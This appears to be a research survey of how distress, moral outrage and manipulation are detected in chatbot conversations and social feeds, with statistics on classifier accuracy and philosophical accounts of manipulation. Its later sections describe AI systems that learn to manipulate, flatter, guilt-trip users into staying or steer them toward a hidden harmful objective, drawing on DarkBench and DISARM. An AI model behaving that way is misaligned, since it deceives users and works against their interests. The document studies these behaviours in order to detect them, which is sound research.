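Phang and colleagues describe the classifiers as a source of descriptive statistics rather than precise readings of individual conversations. That seems right, because random errors matter less in a comparison of thousands of people than in a decision to show one person a helpline banner or call their parent. Phang and colleagues also point out that flagging a conversation whenever any one message is flagged produces more false positives in long conversations. Heavy users would be especially likely to look emotional for this reason alone.

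### Tests on real conversations

Several tests published in 2026 used real people's conversations with chatbots. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which runs Ash. A separate classifier monitors Ash's users for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. To find what it had missed, the researchers had a language model judge every session four times, and clinicians read the 344 sessions that the model had flagged and the classifier had not.

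The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of these sessions. The classifier had flagged another 456 of the judge's sessions. Even if all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the true cases that the judge flagged. The real figure could easily be lower, since nobody read the sessions that neither system flagged. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions. Stamatis and colleagues divide the other three by all 800 sessions the judge flagged, for a failure rate of 0.38%, but clinicians had found no risk in 264 of those 800. Leaving out those 264 gives a failure rate of at least 0.56%, which is still low.

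One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not respond, but Ash recognised the code and offered crisis resources. The case favours giving a detector the whole conversation history, because the words in the code had no general connection with suicide.

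Suicidal thoughts or self-harm were also much more common in these conversations than in ordinary ChatGPT use, appearing in up to 2.7% of sessions. At that base rate, about 72% of flags from the detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct, instead of 12.5%.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied an even more selected group of 19 people. Their 391,562 messages to and from chatbots showed signs of delusion, and they or their families said that using chatbots had harmed them. A language model flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and two of the researchers upheld 69 of those flags (85%). They upheld only 82 of 133 flags for violent thoughts (62%). The team had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and checked only the flagged messages for these two categories, so the number of missed messages is unknown.

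The 69 messages are about 0.02% of the total. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of all ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a group with severe problems appears to have a lower rate than the general public. This is probably because OpenAI counted implicit signs, while Moore and colleagues counted explicit statements and set a strict threshold. They also needed many revisions to get their model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and they advise caution about any prevalence figure from a language model.

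Delusions are harder to identify in users than in chatbots. The classifier in *The Dynamics of Delusion* had a precision of 67% and a sensitivity of 80% on users' messages, compared with 75% and 82% on the chatbot's. Human raters also agreed less about the users' messages (a kappa of 0.53, against 0.60). This may be partly because a rater has to decide whether a person believes what they have written. *AI Psychosis* (2026) avoided that judgement by labelling Reddit posts by the forum they came from. Two annotators' labels for a sample of 100 posts matched the forum labels 80% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels can partly succeed by recognising the topics a community discusses.

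In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose detecting eight chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for its sake, instead of the user's state. They argue that psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations, so a company cannot detect it from a single exchange. Their best system had an average precision of 86% and a sensitivity of 76% on held-out examples, mostly from artificial conversations. On real conversations with the companion app Replika, precision was about 76%, with wide uncertainty. Another of their detectors often flagged Replika for claiming to have a body, apparently because it treated stage directions in role-play as literal claims.

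This approach avoids defining distress, but it needs a theory of which chatbot behaviours cause harm. Akpinar and colleagues say that researchers still have to link their measurements to what happens to users. Their detector would also miss a suicidal user whose chatbot did nothing wrong.

### When a crude flag is good enough

A detector with a precision of 12.5% produces seven false alarms for every correct flag. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. It seems worth interrupting seven people with a banner to offer help to one who is planning suicide. A novelist flagged by mistake can ignore it and carry on writing. The developer therefore doesn't have to settle what distress is, or even be confident that this particular user is in distress.

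This is a good defence of banners, and it favours a low threshold. Ash takes a similar approach. Its classifier can display a banner when someone mentions a past suicide attempt, while the chatbot continues an ordinary supportive conversation. But Platformer points out that a person at risk can ignore a banner as easily as a novelist can. People who see many irrelevant banners may also stop reading them. The banner also has to suit the problem, and a suicide helpline is a poor response to someone who feels invincible and is about to drive after two nights without sleep.

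A chatbot that detects distress may not give even a mild response. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. In Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56% of the messages expressing suicidal thoughts.

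More intrusive responses need better evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. When somebody reports a user to Anthropic, the company assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. Messaging a parent is more intrusive than showing a banner but less intrusive than a police visit. It might save a teenager's life, but a false alarm could reveal private writing to a parent who reacts badly.

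ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, can alert parents in some high-risk situations. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute suspects alerts depend on accumulated history rather than how serious a message is. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

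If the institute is right about accumulated history, waiting for repeated signs would reduce false alarms to parents, but it would also delay help for a teenager who mentions suicide only once.

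## Detecting moral outrage

A distress detector is supposed to help the person who wrote the message, whereas platforms and researchers look for moral outrage mostly because of its effect on other people, such as the readers it may anger and the person being blamed. The developer of an outrage detector has to decide whether to judge a post by what its author felt, what it says or how it comes across.

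### Outrage and its neighbours

Social psychologists usually use "moral outrage" for anger at someone who has violated a standard of justice or fairness. Rothschild and Keefer (2017), in *A cleansing fire*, give the example of Americans who were furious with companies such as Apple for profiting from the exploitation of Chinese workers, though many of them had bought iPhones. People can feel ordinary anger without a moral violation, as when a laptop loses their work, and they can feel disgust without one, as when food is rotten. Contempt, the feeling that someone is beneath you, can be calm.

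Toxicity describes the manner of a comment. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, treats a comment as toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. An insult about someone's haircut is therefore toxic, even though it accuses nobody of wrongdoing. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* scored toxicity and outrage with separate tools and found that both were higher among users with more exposure to misinformation. Researchers who measured only one could easily credit it with the other's effects.

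Whether hostility counts as partisan animosity depends on its target. *The Manifestation of Affective Polarization on Social Media* (Overgaard, Lukito and Soorholtz) defines affective polarization, a closely related idea, as hostility towards one's political adversaries. Rage at an airline for injuring a passenger is outrage, but it isn't partisan.

Psychologists disagree about whether outrage is a distinct emotion. According to *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent*, it is a response to culpable intent combined with severe harm, and anger, contempt and disgust do not follow the same pattern. *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust on Moral Outrage and Judgments* supports the view that outrage is a blend of anger and disgust. In its first experiment, anger at sexual assault or at people picketing funerals predicted outrage only when participants also felt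 at least moderate disgust, and disgust predicted it only when they also felt moderate anger. But in a second experiment, with mock jurors and photographs of a murder victim, disgust predicted outrage at every level of anger, which fits poorly with the idea that outrage needs both.

Other psychologists doubt that moral outrage is a separate emotion. Daniel Batson has argued that apparent anger at injustice is often anger on behalf of oneself or a victim one cares about. Some experiments have found that a violation of moral values can anger people even when it does nobody serious harm. This is evidence against Batson's view, but also against the claim that outrage requires severe harm. Jessop, Kim and Sloman, in *Violations of Moral Standards versus Emotional Reactions*, question whether outrage even requires a moral violation.

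Expressing outrage can also be a public act of blame. Someone who posts "shame on this company" accuses it, invites others to join in and shows followers where he stands, and he can do this without feeling angry. Goldenberg and Willer's *Amplification of emotion on social media* cites research suggesting that people express more anger online to signal their group membership or to influence others. A post like this is itself outrage if outrage is an act of blame, but only an indicator of outrage if outrage is an emotion.

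### The Digital Outrage Classifier

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues introduced the Digital Outrage Classifier in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). The classifier labels tweets as containing moral outrage or not. The researchers told raters that a person expresses outrage if the person has feelings in response to a perceived violation of their personal morals, the feelings consist of emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt, and the feelings go with reactions such as blaming someone, holding them responsible or wanting to punish them.

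This definition draws on most of the competing accounts. It requires a feeling, allows a mixture of emotions and includes blame. But the raters had only the tweets, so they had to infer the feelings from the words. Brady and colleagues accept this limit and present their conclusions as claims about the expression of outrage, not the emotion.

The training data were 26,000 tweets about five controversies. Most (16,000) concerned Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee whom a woman had accused of sexual assault. Brady and colleagues chose this episode because it outraged both liberals and conservatives. Five raters from each side judged each of these tweets. Experts labelled 2,500 tweets on each of the other four topics. The share of tweets that expressed outrage ranged from 20% for those about an airline's violent removal of a passenger to 53% for those about a ban on transgender people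 in the US military.

The ten raters' averaged judgements had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. By the standard formula for such averages, one rater's reliability would be only about 0.31, so individuals must often have disagreed about whether a tweet expressed outrage. Political differences do not seem to explain this, because groups of five raters were about equally reliable whether they mixed liberals and conservatives (0.69) or not (0.70).

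The classifier agreed with the labels on 75% of tweets. About 44% of the tweets expressed outrage, so labelling every tweet "no outrage" would have been right 56% of the time. Flagging every tweet about Kavanaugh or the military ban, and no others, would have been right 59% of the time, so the classifier must have learned something about how people express outrage, beyond the topic. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.71. If that score refers to the outrage category, the classifier caught about 70% of outraged tweets and wrongly flagged about 21% of the others. At those rates, only about 15% of its flags would be correct on a feed where one post in twenty expressed outrage.

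Brady and colleagues also compared the classifier with eight experts on 500 tweets. The experts' combined reliability was 0.88, and it averaged 0.87 when the classifier replaced one of them. This is some evidence that the classifier judges outrage about as well as an expert, but seven of the eight judges were still experts, so a somewhat worse judge would have lowered the figure only a little. The classifier's output correlated only weakly (0.11) with that of a program trained to detect negative sentiment. Brady and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier detects something more specific than negative sentiment, but the correlation would also be low if the sentiment program worked badly on political tweets.

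The 75% comes from a version of the classifier that Brady and colleagues trained and tested on all five topics pooled, so it does not measure how well the classifier would do on a new controversy. They had trained an earlier version on the Kavanaugh tweets and tested it on the other topics. They advise researchers to run new validity checks before using the classifier on other topics or platforms.

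They used the classifier to study whether people learn to express outrage. Across 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users, a user whose outraged tweets received twice the usual likes and shares expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics. In two experiments, 240 participants chose which of two tweets to repost to a simulated network and could earn a bonus for collecting likes. When outraged tweets brought more likes, participants chose them more and more often. They were reposting other people's words for money, so their choices could change even if they felt no more or less outraged.

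### What authors felt and what observers saw

Brady then led a study, published in 2023, that used machine learning to find people who were tweeting about American politics with high or low levels of outrage. Within 15 minutes of their posting, the researchers asked them how outraged and how happy they had felt (Northwestern University, *People online might not be as outraged as you think*, 2023). Other people then judged the same tweets. *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) reports 333 authors and 650 observers over three field studies.

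Observers saw more outrage in social media posts than the posters reported, but did not overestimate the posters' happiness. People who spent more time on social media learning about politics overestimated outrage more. *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the field studies, and reproduced the effects after correcting it.

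It is less clear who was mistaken. Authors may have exaggerated their outrage in their tweets, or played it down when a researcher asked. The authors who replied to a stranger's message may also have been calmer than those who didn't. Published accounts differ on what the observers judged. According to Northwestern, they rated how outraged the authors had been; according to Dolan, they rated how much outrage the authors expressed. If Dolan's wording is right, part of the gap may have arisen because authors wrote more angrily than they felt and observers rated the writing accurately. Brady told Dolan that exaggeration by authors could not fully explain the result, but that the study was not designed to separate exaggeration from observers' bias.

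Either way, a classifier trained on observers' labels would reproduce the gap, because training rewards agreement with those labels. Suppose raters see outrage in 50 tweets, but only 35 of the people who wrote them felt any. A classifier that copied the raters perfectly would have a precision of 100% when tested against their labels, but 70% as a detector of felt outrage. Adding raters would not solve the problem if they all over-read outrage in the same way. The Digital Outrage Classifier was trained on such labels, so researchers should not use its scores to estimate how many people are outraged.

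For some purposes, though, the observers' reading is the right target. In the 2023 study's experiments with simulated feeds, participants who saw more of the tweets whose outrage observers had overestimated thought the whole network was more outraged and found outrage more acceptable there. Those effects depend on how a tweet comes across, even if its author was calm. A message-side detector meant to predict them should therefore be trained on labels from observers, preferably ones who resemble the feed's readers. A person-side tool, such as a prompt suggesting that an angry user wait before posting, would need labels from authors.

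### Three posts about an airline

Suppose three people post about the airline that injured a passenger. The first writes, "Lovely service. Do you break everyone's nose or just gold members'?" She is furious, so on most theories her sarcasm expresses outrage, and it certainly assigns blame. Raters who knew the story would probably recognise the outrage. A classifier given only the text might miss it, because "lovely" and "gold members" are unusual in an accusation of assault. That would be an ordinary error, which better training data might fix.

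The second writes, "I am SHAKING. This is DISGUSTING." He has barely read the story and wants approval. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* says that each moral-emotional word in a political tweet raises its chance of being shared by 20%, which gives people a reason to perform outrage. It also says it is unclear whether online outrage is real or performed. By Brady and colleagues' definition, the post is not outrage, because he has no feelings about a violation. Their raters would almost certainly label it as outrage, and so would a good classifier trained on their labels. Better training data of the same kind would not change this, because nothing in the post distinguishes him from someone who means it.

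The third writes, "The company injured a paying customer. Its chief executive should resign, and the officers should face charges." The writer blames the company and demands punishment, but a rater would have to guess whether the writer feels anger, contempt or only a sense of duty. The outraged tweets that Brady and colleagues give as examples all contain insults, capitals or words such as "disgust", so a classifier trained on similar tweets could easily miss this post. On the view that outrage is an act of blame, however, it is the clearest example of the three.

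### Ranking feeds

If posts expressing outrage make readers outraged, moving those posts down the feed should calm people. Researchers have come close to testing this, but with measures that only partly overlap with outrage.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users, without altering anyone's live feed. One set contained the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated how angry each tweet's author seemed and how angry each tweet made them. Compared with the most recent tweets, those chosen by the ranking were rated 0.47 SD higher for the author's apparent anger and 0.27 SD higher for the reader's own anger.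 For political tweets, the differences were 0.75 SD and 0.37 SD.

Readers' anger rose with the anger they perceived in the text, but not equally. The two ratings have different spreads, so the result does not show that about half the anger was passed on. Because the same person gave both ratings, some readers may have attributed their own anger to the author. GPT-4's labels for the authors' emotions showed a similar pattern, so such misattribution is unlikely to explain the whole result.

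Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed live feeds on X in experiments with 1,256 participants. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added them to others'.

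Users whose feeds had 91% fewer flagged posts than the control group's rated their anger 5.05 points lower on a 100-point scale while scrolling. Users who saw 23% more rated it 5.13 points higher. The timing of the questions may explain why such different changes had almost equal effects. The extension asked them just after an added post, or where a flagged post would have been, so they measured an immediate reaction more than a general mood. In a survey after the experiment, which asked how often participants had felt various emotions on social media that week, neither group differed significantly from its control group. The effect may have faded, or the survey's five-point scale may have been too coarse to detect it.

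The largest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used outrage scores. It tested five ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 people. One system scored each post with Perspective's classifiers for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, then subtracted its scores for qualities such as insult, identity attack and moral outrage. This system reduced hostility between parties by 0.042 SD, while a version that only promoted the good qualities had no significant effect. The comparison does not show that demoting outrage caused the reduction, because the two versions did not differ significantly from each other and the first also demoted insults and identity attacks.

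Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being across all five systems. Their results also suggest that a feed can upset people without containing much outrage. Adding posts from reputable news organisations reduced hostility between parties by about as much (0.044 SD), but users reported fewer good experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues don't know why, though they note that negative news can cause negative emotions. A sober report of an atrocity may outrage readers more than angry posts about it do.

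So reducing hostile political content did slightly reduce readers' anger at the moment of reading. None of these experiments shows that reducing outrage in posts reduces outrage in readers. Piccardi and colleagues' classifier could flag a calm argument for ignoring an election result, and would miss a furious post about a neighbour who beats his dog. They asked readers about anger, which might be outrage at the other party or irritation with the people posting angrily about it. A direct test would rank posts by outrage alone and ask readers what they were angry about.

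### When outrage is deserved

Even if such a test showed that demoting outraged posts reliably calmed readers, it would still be unclear whether the platform had prevented a harm, because some outrage is justified. Brady and colleagues point out that outrage motivates people to punish wrongdoing and to act together for social change, and they leave it to others to judge whether amplifying it is good or bad. According to Penn State, a literature review led by two of its psychologists suggests that outrage can inspire long-term collective action even when viral blaming has bad short-term effects.

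The evidence that online outrage leads to action is mixed. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports on a study that applied the Digital Outrage Classifier to 1.2 million posts linking to petitions. Outrage helped the petitions spread, but it did not always lead people to sign them. That weakens the case for outrage as a political tool, but people can be right to object to an injustice even if it achieves nothing.

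In the classifier's training data, the amount of outrage is a poor guide to whether the outrage was justified. Video of the airline incident showed a passenger being injured, and 20% of the tweets about it expressed outrage. In another of the five controversies, students in "Make America Great Again" hats appeared to harass a Native American man, and 26% of the tweets expressed outrage. Later footage suggested a more complicated encounter, and several news outlets issued retractions. Both sets of labels could still be entirely correct, because the definition of outrage depends only on whether the tweet's author perceived a violation.

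An author's motives don't determine whether their outrage is justified either. Rothschild and Keefer argue that outrage can relieve guilt, so an iPhone owner might condemn Apple partly to feel better about owning one. That motive would be self-serving, but it has no bearing on how Apple's suppliers treat their workers.

Asking users what they want to see would introduce a different bias. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of tweets that users said they valued, it contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's own ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

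To detect harmful outrage, a platform would need to know whether the accusation is true, whether the response is proportionate and what happens to the person accused. An outrage score measures none of these. Some of the harms are easier to identify without deciding whether anyone is really outraged. For example, a platform worried about mobs could look for threats, or for thousands of strangers contacting one person in a day.

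## What counts as manipulation, and what each definition tells a detector to look for

The same sentence can be manipulation from one speaker and honest advice from another. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the difference, each treating a different fact as decisive. Some of those facts never appear in a conversation, so the account a developer chooses limits what a detector can find.

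*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, updated March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might now charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the benefits, get her to doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation, and none is rational persuasion or coercion, but it is much harder to find anything else they share.

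### Bypassing or subverting reason

On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. A subliminal message that made people buy Coke without thinking would be a clear case, if subliminal messages worked that well. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning completely. She notices the nagging or the guilt, weighs it and gives in. A detector built on this account would need evidence of what went on in the target's mind, and it would hardly ever flag a conversation, because people think about what they read.

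Defenders can widen the account to include any influence that isn't rational. The wider account covers Irving, but it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and a candidate who dresses up for an interview. Defenders could then count some emotional appeals as rational, but they would need a way to tell good emotional appeals from bad ones, which is what the account was supposed to provide.

In a better version, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They deliberately interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that those efforts fall short. It is still unclear which reasons count, since what is best for Tonya may differ from what is morally right or what she cares about. A detector would also need evidence of Irving's intention, which he is unlikely to write down.

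### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, when someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to the choice. A detector based on this account could compare the fear that a message encourages with the actual danger, but it would need facts from outside the conversation.

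Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose ideals matter. Noggle and Claudia Mills think the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion they are trying to induce as faulty, while Jason Hanna thinks it must actually be faulty. A developer who follows Noggle therefore has to find out what the speaker thought, while one who follows Hanna has to check the facts.

Both versions have trouble explaining nagging. If Irving threatens to sulk and means it, Tonya has no false belief and perhaps no unsuitable emotion. Several philosophers therefore treat pressure that falls short of coercion as another form of manipulation. A detector can readily look for such pressure, since threats and repeated requests appear in the text, but manipulation then becomes two things with no obvious connection.

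In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to connect trickery and pressure by arguing that both work through mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This fits a father who thinks his daughter shouldn't have a new phone but buys one to stop her nagging. It fits less well if he sensibly decides that a month of peace is worth the price of the phone. He has made no mistake, but many people would still say that she manipulated him.

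### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they cite journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". The advertisement itself could be perfectly ordinary. The manipulation would lie in the timing, which neither the teenager nor a detector that read the advertisement could see. (Targeting of this kind also requires something very like a distress detector.)

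Anne Barnhill's example of a guilt trip is the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he thinks she should feel that way. She cancels. Mike hides nothing, but his behaviour looks manipulative.

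Klenk (2021) adds in *(Online) manipulation* that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in the car. If she sees through him, the account implies that he has not manipulated her, whatever he intended. Defenders could say that an attempt at hidden influence is enough, but Susser and colleagues hold that a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware.

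Their account does have an advantage, which Klenk acknowledges. If Janice knows exactly what Mike is doing and cancels willingly, it is hard to explain what he did wrong. If she cancels unwillingly, his behaviour begins to resemble coercion. Limiting manipulation to hidden influence avoids this problem, but what Mike did then needs another name. Under this definition, a detector would have to establish what the speaker concealed and what the target noticed.

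### Carelessness and reflective choice

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons for it. The test is whether the manipulator would have chosen the method even if it revealed none. Klenk applies the test to the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. If its designers would have sent them regardless, because they increase use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. (The paper states the answers the other way round at this point, apparently by mistake, since that would contradict its definition.)

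This account covers a great deal of ordinary behaviour, including most selling and much of what parents say to toddlers. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but a company that wanted to stop harmful manipulation would need another theory to decide which flagged cases were harmful. It would also find the best evidence in design documents and experiments, not in the messages. Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because most of them cannot grasp causes. If so, a detector could flag every chatbot message regardless of its content. The suggestion was more plausible in 2021 than it is for current language models, which can explain why someone should see a doctor.

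In 2016 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an action manipulative to the extent that it "fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Shouting at a cyclist who is about to hit a car door doesn't appeal to reflection, but nobody would call it manipulation. Sunstein can answer that the shout engaged her reflection sufficiently because there was no time for more. But a detector would then have to judge how much reflection each situation calls for and whether the person managed it. In a 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition is possible, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for the legal right he proposes against certain forms of manipulation.

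### Incentives without human intent

Philosophers developed most of these accounts for people, who have aims. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, cite a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues that characterises AI manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives matter because a model can learn to influence people in ways that nobody at the company planned. For example, if a developer trains a companion app to keep conversations going, and making users feel guilty about leaving keeps them talking, training will make the app do this more often. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, note that training on people's preferences can also reward agreeable or flattering replies.

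However, a system can have an incentive to change people without manipulating them. A maths tutor that earns rewards when its pupils' marks improve has an incentive to change what they believe, and it does so by teaching them. Requiring harm would exclude the tutor, but also a friend who manipulates Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner. Requiring covertness seems more promising. A system would then manipulate someone if it covertly acted on an incentive to change that person, whether or not any human intended it. To apply this definition, an investigator would need to know what the training rewarded. Ideally, they would also retrain the model with a different reward and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

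### Four cases

We can compare the accounts on four cases. The first is Mike's guilt trip. In the second, a doctor tells a patient that a mole may be cancerous and that waiting six months could kill him. The warning is true and in proportion to the danger, and it terrifies him. In the third, a salesman accurately quotes an investment fund's three best years to a buyer but leaves out seven bad ones, which she cannot easily look up. He wants her to think the fund usually does well. In the fourth, a woman openly asks a colleague to speak at her conference and tells him he is a brilliant speaker. She believes it, but he is mediocre. The bottom row of the table covers a hypothetical chatbot using the same words.

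| Account | Open guilt trip | True, frightening warning | Facts chosen to mislead | Sincere flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Subverting reason | No, as Mike thinks the guilt is fitting | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery, by the speaker's standards | No, as Mike thinks the guilt is fitting | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery, by the facts | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | No | Yes | Yes |
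| Pressure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | Only if he misses its effect |
| Carelessness | Yes, if Mike would have said anything that worked | Only if the doctor would have said anything that worked | Yes | Only if she would have said anything that worked |
| Reflective choice | Yes, if guilt crowds out reflection | No, if he can still think it over | Yes | Only if praise crowds out reflection |
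| Covertly acting on an incentive | No | No, unless it serves a hidden aim | Yes, if training rewarded sales | Yes, if training rewarded praise and the user is unaware |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Klenk counts Mike as careless without qualification, but Mike is telling Janice about her parents' distress, which is arguably a reason for her to stay at home.

Seven of the nine accounts can classify the salesman as manipulative, but a detector would need information about the seven bad years to identify him, because everything he says is true and he makes no emotional appeal. The guilt trip is the easiest case to recognise from words alone, but the accounts split almost evenly on it. A detector that relies on wording will therefore tend to do well on cases whose status philosophers dispute, but it will tend to do badly on the salesman, whom most of them would call manipulative. It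 may also classify Mike and the doctor alike, since both frighten someone into changing a plan. The two cases differ in how dangerous New York and the mole really are.

A transcript can show threats, nagging and appeals to guilt. It may show a result, such as Janice writing that she has cancelled, but not whether she would have cancelled anyway. It shows her reasoning only as far as she writes it down, and it cannot show what she failed to notice. The speaker's aims are usually missing. A chatbot's developer has more evidence than an outside researcher because it can also read the hidden instructions the model received, any reasoning the model wrote before replying, and the model's training records.

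### How definitions become lists of cues

Some philosophers think manipulation can't be defined. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that it is a cluster concept. Cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, depending on features such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, and no set of features is both necessary and sufficient. If he is right, it makes sense for a detector to score messages against a list of cues. But he also thinks there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence, so the developer would create one by choosing a threshold.

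El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They quote Susser and colleagues, who describe manipulation as intentional and covert, but their own definition requires neither intent nor concealment. This makes it much easier to apply to a chatbot, whose intentions are obscure, though applying it still requires judging how the output is likely to affect someone's reasoning.

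El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed the research, held workshops with academics, and listed 37 features with clear links to persuasion under six headings. "Manipulative strategies" covers gaslighting, scapegoating, threats, social pressure, false promises, setting groups against each other and provoking negative emotions such as guilt and fear. The other headings cover deception, building trust, seeming human, personalisation and changes to how choices appear. Politeness, saying "I" and remembering what a user said earlier are also on the list because they are linked to persuasion. A detector that gave all 37 features equal weight would therefore flag any assistant that was polite and remembered earlier messages. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky mechanism, and deception and manipulative strategies as the most risky.

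The list covers most of Irving's tactics, including charm, guilt, exaggeration and emotional blackmail. It also includes cherry-picking, which covers the salesman. The clearest omission is nagging. Most cues also lack a test of whether the appeal is justified. Fearmongering has one, because El-Sayed and colleagues define it as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which excludes the doctor's warning. But the warning does provoke a negative emotion, so a rater using the broader heading could mark it. Similarly, making someone feel guilty about planning fraud might not be manipulation.

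Akbulut and colleagues used this framework to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people. To explain what manipulation is, they cite Susser and colleagues, Klenk, and Noggle together. These philosophers can agree about the salesman but disagree about Mike, so what a count of guilt appeals measures depends on which of them is right.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts intended to provoke six patterns, gave them to 14 models and had three of those models label all the replies. The six patterns are brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphization (posing as a person), harmful generation and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text the user wanted reworded). They derived these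 categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions.

DarkBench leaves out much more than the DeepMind list does. It has no category for guilt, fear, peer pressure or gaslighting, so a companion app's guilt-tripping farewell would count only if a rater thought it encouraged friendship. Kran and colleagues tried nine patterns before settling on six, and they acknowledge that nagging and "confirmshaming" (wording a refusal so that it feels shameful) may occur in other products. The benchmark also includes harmful behaviour that doesn't manipulate the user, such as writing an essay in praise of starvation diets because the user asked for one.

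User retention is defined as fostering a sense of friendship with the chatbot, "especially in ways that misrepresent the chatbot's nature". The labelling instructions omit that phrase, so raters check only whether the chatbot fosters friendship in a way that might increase use. On the trickery account, however, the misrepresentation is what makes the behaviour manipulative. The labelling models found user retention in 77% of cases, but the prompts for this category deliberately ask for friendship and support. In one, a user who has had a terrible day says they could really use a friend. A warm reply could count as a dark pattern even if the chatbot was honest about being a machine.

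### Two raters and a hundred replies

Smith and colleagues ran into the labelling problem while building DISARM, an interface that warns people about manipulation during a chat. Their chatbot gave advice while pursuing a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It could use 17 tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority, and five kinds of hidden incentive.

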